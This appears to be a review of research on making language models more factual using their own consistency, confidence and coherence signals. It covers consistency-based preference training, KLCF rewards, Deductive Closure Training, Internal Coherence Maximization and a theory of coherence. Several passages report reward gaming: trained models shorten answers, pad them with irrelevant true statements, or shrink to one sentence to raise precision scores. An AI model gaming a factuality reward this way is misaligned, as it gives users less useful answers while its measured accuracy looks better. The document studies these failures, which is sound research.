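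Another weakness of Tian and colleagues' own score is that it doesn't check whether the largest group of answers agrees with the claim. If the question about the flutist claim is "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model always answers "cello", so the false claim scores 1.00. A and B would then tie at 0.83, and the method discards ties. The score mostly rewards a model for writing about subjects on which its answers are consistent. This can still improve accuracy, because a model that answers consistently about a fact will usually state it correctly in a text too. But the score misses contradictions between what a model writes in a long text and how it answers separate questions.

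The training step is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a request x, a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

where p is the model in training, p₀ is a fixed copy from before training and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred text gains more probability, relative to the fixed copy, than the rejected one.

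### How the early versions compared with using a reference

Tian and colleagues also trained models on the same kind of preference pairs but scored the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per biography for 59 people who were not in the training data.

| Model and training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, ordinary fine-tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% |
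| Llama 1, confidence scores | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia scores | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% |
| Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama 2, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |

Training with confidence scores removed about as many errors as training with Wikipedia, but it also reduced the number of correct claims, while training with Wikipedia increased it. On medical questions, confidence scores raised Llama 1's share of correct claims only from 63.0% to 64.2%, while Wikipedia raised it to 70.7%. The comparison favours Wikipedia somewhat, because the same automatic checker produced the Wikipedia training scores and marked the final texts. Llama 1 supplied the confidence scores in every experiment, so Llama 2 was learning from another model's confidence.

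GPT-3.5 also contributed a lot. In a separate comparison, Tian and colleagues replaced its claims and questions with a simple program that picks out names and has the model fill them in again. With this program, 69.3% of the claims in biographies were correct, compared with 84.0% when GPT-3.5 wrote the claims and questions.

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) score the claim itself with P(True), the model's probability of judging it true. This fixes the flutist problem, but with an untrained judge, Llama 2's share of right claims in biographies rose only from 40.5% to 42.7%. It reached 46.5% when they first trained the judge on about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and a collection of tests, using reference answers to label the model's attempts. With the trained judge, Llama 2 made more right claims per biography (12.1 instead of 8.8) but also more wrong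 ones (14.4 instead of 12.7). They did not test preference training with a reference source. Their only comparison with labelled biographies used ordinary fine-tuning, which brought Llama 1 to 32.2%, compared with 38.3% for their full method.

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, describe a later method that needs neither GPT-3.5 nor isolated questions. They sample 30 answers to a request and treat each sentence as a claim. A small program groups sentences with similar meanings. Each sentence adds one point to its answer's score if it has a match and subtracts one if it doesn't. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

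For Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, this raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 41.7% to 51.8%, while the number of claims fell from 88 to 67. Multiplying these averages suggests that correct claims fell slightly, from about 37 to 35, and wrong ones fell from about 52 to 32. FactAlign, which checks claims against Wikipedia, reached a lower share, 47.1%, but produced more correct claims, about 48. With Llama 3, Chen and colleagues' method increased both accuracy and the number of claims.

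Chen and colleagues then trained Phi-3 for a second round on its own new answers. Its consistency score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but its accuracy on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They suspect the model had overfitted to the training questions.

### Rewarding what a model says as well as what it gets right

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a method that directly addresses the loss of correct claims. It uses two kinds of "fact alignment". One compares an answer with a checklist of facts that the original model can already state. The other uses a separate judge to estimate whether each claim in the answer is true.

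To build the checklists, the researchers sample eight answers to each question from the original model. They split the answers into claims, look up each claim in Wikipedia and label it supported, refuted or unclear. After they remove duplicates and unimportant facts from the supported claims, about 11 remain per question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train the truth judge, a fine-tuned copy of the original model.

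During training, another model compares each new answer with the checklist. If the answer states c of the facts correctly, contradicts x and leaves out m, and the judge gives its claims an average truth score of T, then:

R_recall = c / (c + x + m)

R_precision = c / (c + x)

R_truth = T

The reward for factuality is a weighted sum, and Li and colleagues got the best balance with

R = ¼ · R_recall + ¼ · R_precision + ½ · R_truth

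The reward also includes a small term for general quality, based on a model of human preferences, a penalty for the wrong format, and a penalty that starts when the answer exceeds 850 tokens. The model being trained writes eight answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a checklist has ten facts. A long answer gets six right, contradicts one and omits three, with an average truth score of 0.90. A short answer gets two right and omits eight, with a truth score of 0.98. The short answer has the higher truth score, but the long one gets the higher full reward, 0.81 to 0.79. If the long answer's truth score were 0.84, the short one would get the higher reward. The recall term seems to have been strong enough to encourage length, because answers grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training.

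### Where KLCF uses outside material

| Stage | Outside material |
|---|---|
| Collecting about 13,000 questions | A public question collection, questions written by GPT-4.1 and questions based on Wikipedia articles |
| Sampling answers from the original model | None, apart from worked examples in the prompt |
| Splitting answers into claims | A model trained on the output of the larger Qwen2.5-72B |
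| Labelling claims | Wikipedia, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge |
| Building checklists and training the truth judge | The Wikipedia-based labels |
| Reinforcement learning | No new lookups, but the checklists, the trained judges and a model of human preferences |

Li and colleagues describe the reward as "fully external-knowledge-free", but only in the sense that the last stage looks nothing up. An earlier stage has already used Wikipedia to determine which facts earn a reward. This protects the model from learning some of its own repeated errors, since a false claim that appears in all eight samples should not reach the checklist. The stored labels also cut the time needed to compute rewards to 127 seconds per training step, from 1,056 seconds when a program looks up every claim, though the preparation takes about 20 hours.

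The truth judge may not need much of this help. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14-billion-parameter judge was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the original model given a few worked examples. A checklist made without Wikipedia would have to rely on something like the claims a model repeats across samples. Li and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how well the method would work without external data.

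### Results on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 500 requests for biographies, 250 questions based on Wikipedia articles (LongWiki), 250 requests about particular people and things (LongFact) and 250 especially hard requests (Factory). *Precision* is the share of claims that a reference source supports. *Recall* here is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32 for LongWiki or 64 for LongFact and Factory, capped at 100%. It measures how much supported information an answer contains, but not whether the answer covers the important points.

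The table gives recall, then precision, for the 14-billion-parameter model, except for biographies, where Li and colleagues report only precision.

| Method | Biographies | LongWiki | LongFact | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.8% | 66.1 / 43.5 | 61.4 / 68.5 | 23.9 / 30.2 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 46.0% | 43.5 / 38.1 | 38.0 / 67.6 | 17.9 / 30.4 |
| Rewarding self-evaluation | 52.0% | 49.8 / 56.7 | 23.2 / 71.8 | 12.6 / 33.7 |
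| Rewarding precision, with lookups | 54.8% | 53.2 / 47.3 | 63.4 / 69.0 | 25.3 / 31.8 |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 68.1 / 55.2 | 77.6 / 70.4 | 29.6 / 35.0 |

The self-evaluation method, based on that of Zhang, Peng and colleagues, comes closest to rewarding a model using only its own judgments. It raised precision on every benchmark, but on LongFact it cut recall by more than half, which corresponds to a drop from about 39 supported claims per answer to 15. When GPT-4.1 compared the LongFact answers for accuracy and completeness, it preferred the self-evaluated model's answers to the original model's only 8.6% of the time.

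Chain-of-Verification, which checks a draft with separate questions, lowered recall and did not improve precision much in any setting. But Dhuliawala and colleagues had found that it removed many false claims and few true ones. The difference may come from the models, since an untuned base model could have trouble following a multi-step procedure.

KLCF improved both measures on all three benchmarks that report them, but in different ways. On LongWiki, the averages imply that supported claims stayed at about 21 or 22 per answer while unsupported ones fell from roughly 28 to 18. On LongFact, supported claims rose from about 39 to 50 and unsupported ones probably rose too, from roughly 18 to 21. A reader of a KLCF answer on LongFact would therefore get more correct information and slightly more errors. (These are estimates, because recall has a maximum and the published figures are averages.)

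The smaller and larger models showed the same pattern. On LongFact, recall rose from 52.2% to 72.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 53.1% to 78.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model, while precision rose by 7.5 and 5.6 points. KLCF also helped a version of the 14-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Its LongFact recall rose from 41.2% to 68.6%, but its precision rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

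Much of the gain may come simply from rewarding the model for making more claims. Li and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for precision, based on lookups, and another for the number of claims. On a score that combines precision and recall, this model came close to KLCF on LongFact (68.5% compared with 69.2%) and slightly beat it on Factory (24.7% compared with 24.2%). KLCF was clearly better on LongWiki (65.1% compared with 61.0%).

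The benchmarks are also not fully independent of the training. Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the claims for training and graded the final answers, and three of the four benchmarks used Wikipedia text that the researchers had indexed themselves. A model could therefore learn to make claims that this checker tends to accept.

### What happens when the reward covers only truth

Li and colleagues varied the weights to see what each part of the reward contributes. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's LongFact answers above the original model's.

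| Weights: recall, precision, truth | LongWiki: recall / precision | LongFact: recall / precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 67.8 / 42.4 | 72.9 / 67.2 | 95.0% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 68.1 / 55.2 | 77.6 / 70.4 | 94.6% |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 43.4 / 67.9 | 64.2 / 76.1 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9 / 72.4 | 63.3 / 79.3 | 36.8% |

When the truth score was the only reward, precision was highest, but recall on LongWiki fell by almost half. The researchers had trained this judge on Wikipedia labels, so better labels alone don't remove the incentive to say less. On LongFact, recall stayed slightly above the original model's 61.4%, but GPT-4.1 usually preferred the original answers. The model may have learned to make true claims that didn't help answer the question, which still count towards recall if they are supported.

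Researchers studying rewards from outside judges have measured both problems more directly. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a reward of 1 if an answer contained no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. They also had other models list the points a good answer to each question should cover.

| Model | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Claims per answer | Coverage score |
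|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4% | 16.0 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 41.2% | 11.7 | 0.334 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 20.6% | 19.4 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after | 51.2% | 8.6 | 0.163 |

Shorter answers could account for most of this improvement. If every claim has the same independent chance q of being supported, an answer with n claims is free of errors with probability qⁿ. With q fixed, making fewer claims would raise this probability from 21% to about 32% for the first model and about 50% for the second. By this rough calculation, the second model's individual claims became hardly any more reliable.

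Wang and colleagues then combined rewards for support and for coverage of the listed points with a small reward for overall preference. With this combination, Qwen made 24.9 claims per answer and scored 0.499 on coverage, and 27.3% of its answers had no unsupported sentences. Rewarding coverage alone produced 36 claims per answer, but only 9.7% of the answers had no unsupported sentences. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also finds that models exploit rewards based only on coverage, and adds a requirement that each part of an answer be correct and necessary.

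A model can also raise its precision by adding safe but irrelevant statements. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons. Another variant won even fewer, and the researchers found that general true statements had inflated both its precision and its number of supported claims.

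*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such filler is. The researchers reproduced five training methods, including FactAlign and the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and compared them on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the five rewards long answers with the model's own fact checks. Among the methods that produced long answers, about two fifths of the answers contained true claims that didn't address the request. Counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other factual requests.

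Training may not have caused this filler. The untrained model wrote about 1.4 irrelevant but supported claims per biography, compared with 1.1 after training with the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. However, Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth of that method's original training steps, so the model had less time to exploit the reward.

None of the five methods substantially improved on the untrained model in this comparison. That also weakens Chen and colleagues' result, since FactAlign was the method they had to beat. But Amatya and colleagues trained only small add-on sets of parameters, with less computation than the original papers, so longer training might help more.

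The most extreme case was FAITH, which uses repeated answers to estimate whether a model knows a fact. Its developers proposed it as a general method but built its reward for short questions with a known answer. After training with FAITH, the model answered requests for biographies with about one sentence, which contained 0.4 supported claims on average. These short answers gave it the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but a recall of 1.9%. On the other factual requests, most of its answers contained no claims. Its precision there was 10.1% counting these answers as zero and 78.1% excluding them.

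### Newer rewards based on a model's own signals

Other work tries to get a better signal from the model before using it for training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting false claims. A probe takes much less compute to run than a separate fact check, but the project also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence to each claim in a long answer, so that low-confidence claims can be filtered out. During training, external knowledge determines which claims are correct. Both methods use what a model represents about its own claims, but they still rely on outside labels to determine what is true.

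*Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead trains models to reason about whether a fact is valid, without external verification. It compares this method with others that rely on knowledge probing or on agreement between repeated answers. Those methods reduced wrong answers mainly by declining to answer, which also removed many correct answers. The new method lost fewer correct answers, so a model may be able to learn to be more selective without simply saying less.

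## Choosing the set of answers that fit together best

Answers about different facts constrain each other. If a model says that a woman was born in 1955 and that she turned 30 in 1990, the two answers conflict. A program can collect many such answers and look for the combination that is most plausible as a whole. This differs from training a model to write what it judges correct, which compares two judgments of the same answer, and from the rewards for long texts, which mostly score each claim by itself.

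Several early systems looked for the most consistent set of answers without changing the model. BeliefBank, by Nora Kassner and colleagues (2021), stored a model's yes-or-no answers with its confidence in each, plus rules from outside the model, such as that birds have wings. ConCoRD, by Eric Mitchell and colleagues (2022), took several candidate answers to each question and used a second model to estimate which of them implied or contradicted each other. Maieutic prompting, by Jaehun Jung and colleagues (2022), had the model explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then do the same for each explanation. Each system passed the confidences and logical links to a *solver*, a program that looks for the true-or-false labels that best fit them all.

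### An example with three statements

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to three statements about Emperor Meiji of Japan, who died in 1912:

- "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan": 0.6
- "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji": 0.2
- "Taishō succeeded Meiji as emperor": 0.9

The first statement implies the second and contradicts the third. The score for each combination of labels is the product of the probabilities of its three labels.

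| Last emperor | None since | Taishō succeeded | Score | Allowed by the links? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | 0.432 | No |
| False | False | True | 0.288 | Yes |
| True | True | True | 0.108 | No |
| False | True | True | 0.072 | Yes |
| True | False | False | 0.048 | No |
| False | False | False | 0.032 | Yes |
| True | True | False | 0.012 | Yes |
| False | True | False | 0.008 | Yes |

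Judging each statement separately would give the labels in the top row, which contradict each other. The best allowed combination labels the first statement false, even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5. The solver would keep this false statement only if the model gave it a probability above about 0.97.

The correction works because the model is right about the related statements. If it gave "none since" a probability of 0.8 and "Taishō succeeded" only 0.1, the best allowed combination would mark both false statements as true and the true one as false. The solver changes isolated beliefs to fit the related ones, regardless of which are right.

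### Training on the consequences of a claim

In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of reasoning to produce training data. Deductive Closure Training (DCT) starts from a *seed* statement. The model writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each one is true. A program then uses the scoring rule in the example to pick the most probable allowed combination, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Pres and colleagues compare this to one round of *posterior regularisation*, which finds the set of predictions closest to the model's own that satisfies some constraints, and trains the model towards it.

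The rule checks only links to the seed, so the table allows the fourth row, in which Japan has had no emperor since Meiji, yet Taishō succeeded him. The links can also be wrong. When Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 generated implications and contradictions by hand, 74 were valid. Having the model double-check its links raised the valid share to 82% but discarded about two thirds of the statements. If the model rejects an invalid "implication" of a true seed, the seed may end up labelled false.

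### Results with and without trusted seeds

The seeds can come from the model or from a trusted source. The researchers tested both with Llama 2 7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. In the first test, the model wrote about 100 seed claims, which DCT expanded to 586 statements. In the second, the researchers drew 20 labelled claims and used the true ones as seeds.

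| Training | Source of seeds | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | – | 71.7% |
| Seeds only, labelled by the model | Model | 80.0% |
| Full DCT | Model | 83.5% |
| DCT without choosing a consistent set | Model | 77.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Trusted | 77.2% |
| Full DCT | Trusted | 80.6% |
| Full DCT | Both | 84.9% |

The model's own seeds did better than trusted ones, but they produced 586 training statements instead of 40. About 8 of the 12 points gained without trusted seeds came from training on the model's claims alone, before adding any implications or contradictions. The extra 3.5 points for the full method are uncertain, since results varied by 3 to 5 points over three runs. The version without trusted seeds still used five labelled statements in the prompt for estimating truth, such as "The moon is made of obsidian" (false).

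In a second test, training on contradictions as well as seeds made the model noticeably more coherent but no more accurate. The test has 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. Before training, the model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. Training on seeds alone reduced this to 20.4%, and adding contradictions reduced it to 12.0%. But the model labeled both claims correctly in 47.6% of pairs with or without the contradictions, and its accuracy was 72.2% without them and 72.0% with them.

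Akyürek and colleagues also give conditions under which a simplified form of DCT can't lower the probability of a right answer. At least a share p* of the seed answers must be right, and seeing a right one must multiply the probability of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/p* on average. With p* = 0.8, a right seed answer would have to raise a probability of 40% to at least 50%. If most seed answers were wrong, the right ones would have to help far more.

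The researchers also used trusted seeds to test whether the model could draw conclusions from new information. They taught it counterfactual statements, then asked questions that required combining each one with other knowledge. With ten new statements, accuracy was 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% after the best version of DCT. With 1,000 statements, accuracy was 4.1% and 15.4%, respectively. In another test, the researchers trained the model on facts like "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and asked for Karen Lawrence's child. DCT raised accuracy from 2.2% to 48.3%, but accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

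When DCT treats a false statement as true, it draws further conclusions from it just as it would from a true one. In a test that counts such conclusions as successes, the model was given the invented claim that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo. It recalled that the sport is popular in Finland and concluded that Billups was born there.

### Labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a whole dataset at once, without the seeds. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) designed it for base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their theory is that pretraining has already taught these models concepts like truthfulness, and that further training only has to bring those concepts out.

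Each item x in the dataset is a question with a proposed answer, and its label y is "True" or "False". For a labelled dataset D, *mutual predictability* measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing all the others as examples:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled items)

Labels that follow one concept the model understands get a high score, because each of them helps to predict the rest. But labelling everything "True" also makes the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts I(D), the number of logical conflicts between labels:

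U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The constant α is usually 50. The logical rules are simple. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B isn't better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. The logical rule allows both "False, True, False, True" and "True, False, True, False". Unlike Contrast-Consistent Search, ICM can pick the right one, because it also uses what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

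Checking every combination of labels for thousands of items is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to eight items and resolves any conflicts.
2. It picks an item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items with logical links to labelled ones are up to 100 times likelier to be picked.
3. The model chooses the likelier label for this item, given all the other labelled items.
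4. If the new label creates a conflict, the program tries the allowed labels for the conflicting pair and keeps the ones that raise U most.
5. It accepts the change if U rises by some amount Δ. If U falls, so that Δ is negative, it accepts the change with probability exp(Δ/T).

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 · ln n), where n is the number of steps so far. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor set of labels. ICM needed between two and four steps per item on average.

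### How ICM compares with human and true labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model judges whether a proposed answer is right. In GSM8K, it judges solutions to school mathematics problems. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the last task, it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the others. The table gives the models' accuracy on new items after training on each kind of label.

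| Task | True labels | Human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Contrast-Consistent Search reached only 63.0% on TruthfulQA, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best layer and direction. On the gender task, five human annotators got about 60% right. The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because each training label came from one person, while each test label came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's labels may have matched the majority's preferences better than a single annotator's labels do.

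Wen and colleagues also found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the method on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on a different base model. In all four tasks, though, the model judges answers supplied by someone else, so the results show that ICM can improve a validator but don't show that it makes the model write more accurate text.

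In a larger experiment, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't measure factual accuracy.

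ICM's labels also worked better as examples than equally accurate labels with random errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same effect on four other datasets, with a gain of about eight points on two opinion surveys. On one of these, the equally accurate but less coherent labels worked no better than no examples. A coherent set of labels apparently helps the model identify which concept to apply. For the same reason, the model would probably learn the wrong concept efficiently from a coherent set of wrong labels.

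### How much of the gain comes from coherence

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and 68% with true ones. Simply asking the model for labels, removing the conflicts and fine-tuning on the result almost matched true labels on both datasets. Much of the improvement probably comes from showing a base model what kind of answer to give.

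The low starting point also exaggerated the gains. The original prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models usually produce a number. In one illustration, the model answered a prompt asking for the capital of France with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained examples with random labels.

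TruthfulQA has a more serious problem, because the consistency rule may have leaked right answers. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule forced two answers to a question to have the same label whenever their true labels were the same. One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. Several of the proposed answers contradict each other but are all false, so if the model recognises one of them as false, the rule labels the others correctly. The leak can't fully explain the TruthfulQA results, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made them only moderately worse. On Alpaca, removing the rule almost always led ICM to give every item the same label.

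Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 items. On the gender task, accuracy reached 65%, then drifted down to 60%. They confirmed that they had used the original settings, and other researchers told them of similar trouble. A developer who had the right answers could stop the search when accuracy peaked, but would have less need for the method.

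The method also takes a lot of computation. Every step recalculates a prediction for each labelled item, so the total work grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 items with the 70B model took hours on four high-end processors. Wen and colleagues describe a faster variant that trains the model on most of the labels and has it relabel the rest.

### When another pattern is more obvious than truth

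ICM can only find a concept that is already *salient* to the model, meaning one the model readily uses to tell the items apart. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun. They defined that poem as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task revealed their preference.

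It is worse when the labels fit together well but follow a different concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to provoke this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced ICM with *bootstrapping*, a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. In bootstrapping, the model labels some items, then sees those labels as examples while it labels the items again. They also tested several kinds of probe.

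One test paired each GSM8K problem with a right solution, a wrong solution and a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, adding punctuation to one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. The methods seem to have tracked the character's opinion because it was more salient than the style of the text.

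Another dataset contained political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, bootstrapping and every other method except one kind of combined probe produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, adds that bootstrapping on political opinions ended with every liberal answer marked correct. Those opinions had no right answer, so the ideal method would have been unsure about all of them.

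These are the closest published tests of labels that are coherent but misleading. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy and the 70B version for opinions, without letting either model reason first. ICM might have done somewhat better or worse, but its score does not favour truth over political leaning if the model can predict both equally well. Canavan and colleagues point out that such a failure could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no right answers to check against.

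### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁ to aₙ to questions x₁ to xₙ as

χ = log₂ p(a₁ | x₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | x₂, x₁, a₁) + … + log₂ p(aₙ | xₙ, all earlier questions and answers)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole set. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but the model predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. The theory assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of real models.

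In their example, a model has to say which sauce someone puts on burgers and which on fries. It gives the possible pairs these probabilities:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.30 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. But mayonnaise isn't the most likely answer to either question on its own. Its total probability for burgers is 0.30, compared with 0.35 for mustard.

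Coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits an ideal code based on the model's probabilities would need to record the answers. The mayonnaise pair would need about 1.74 bits, and mustard and ketchup about 2.51. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the set of answers with the shortest description. Statisticians have long used description-length regularisation, which favours short descriptions, to avoid *overfitting*, where a hypothesis matches the known cases but fails on new ones.

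Choosing the most coherent set can also lower the expected number of right answers. If the probabilities in the example are accurate, answering "mayonnaise" twice gives the best chance of getting both answers right (30%), but an average of only 0.6 right answers, compared with 0.7 for "mustard" and "ketchup". When a model's isolated answers already make full use of the information in the model, choosing the most coherent set can't raise the expected number of right answers. The gains from ICM must therefore come from isolated answers that don't fully use that information, for instance because a base model with no examples doesn't understand the task.

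### What the guarantee covers

The first theorem assumes that someone knows the right answers to N randomly chosen questions. Let B be the description length of a set of answers in bits, and let δ be the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of every possible set on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the N known ones by at most

√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N))

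Qiu and colleagues then consider a method that scores each set of answers by its accuracy on the known questions, minus a penalty that grows with the length of the set's description, and picks the set with the highest score. Coherent sets have shorter descriptions and so receive smaller penalties, which means coherence acts as the regulariser.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each answer takes half a bit to describe given the others, and δ is 5%. With 1,000 known answers, the two accuracies could still differ by up to 71 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points would take about 50,000 known answers, 50 times the number of questions.

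The main theorem asks which *prior*, the probability distribution that defines the description lengths, gives the best guarantee. Let Q be the distribution from which the right set of answers comes, P the prior and L = log₂(1/δ). Leaving out a small correction and a term that doesn't depend on the prior, the theorem has the form

accuracy ≥ (average accuracy of sets drawn from Q) − √(2L/N) − √(2/(N·L)) · KL(Q‖P)

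KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P approximates Q and is zero when they are the same. The best prior is therefore the available one that most closely approximates the source of the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that for language tasks this is a pretrained model, because it has learned from the largest available sample.

The theorem requires L to be much larger than the expected description length. With descriptions of 500 bits, δ would have to be far smaller than 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. Unless N is well above 1,000, the term √(2L/N) then exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the result concerns a worst-case lower bound, so another regulariser could do better on typical tasks, and that they haven't compared coherence with any alternative.

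ICM also doesn't use any known answers, while the theorem's method does. For this case, the researchers conjecture that maximising coherence alone has the same effect under certain conditions, because the pretrained model already reflects the text it learned from. They give a heuristic argument for this but no proof.

Their experiments are small but broadly encouraging. The researchers had Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly redo part of a set of 100 mathematics problems, using its current answers to the rest as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate test problems. In another experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave GPT-5's deceptive solutions higher probabilities than its honest ones when it saw each alone. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped to predict each other.

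Answers can also become more coherent in ways unrelated to truth. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and four emotional questions repeatedly, each time showing it its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this set of questions because it showed the effect most clearly.

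### The pretraining data as the source of supervision

If the theory is right, the pretraining text provides the supervision that would otherwise come from labels, because the model learned from it which statements tend to appear together. A search could also find a set of answers that scores as coherent under a model with random parameters, but that set would have no connection to the facts.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "the source of the right answers" to "the source of the training text". Pretraining teaches a model to approximate what people write, which is a poor guide to the truth when many people repeat the same falsehood. ICM's results on TruthfulQA suggest that a large model can often recognise popular misconceptions, perhaps because it has also read corrections of them, but the possible leak makes it hard to know how often it can do so.

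Qiu and colleagues discuss the objection that coherence could favour a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories conflict with the rest of the pretraining data and therefore score poorly. They require the true set of answers to have a shorter description than an average set drawn from the model, and accept that the method may otherwise settle on a coherent falsehood.

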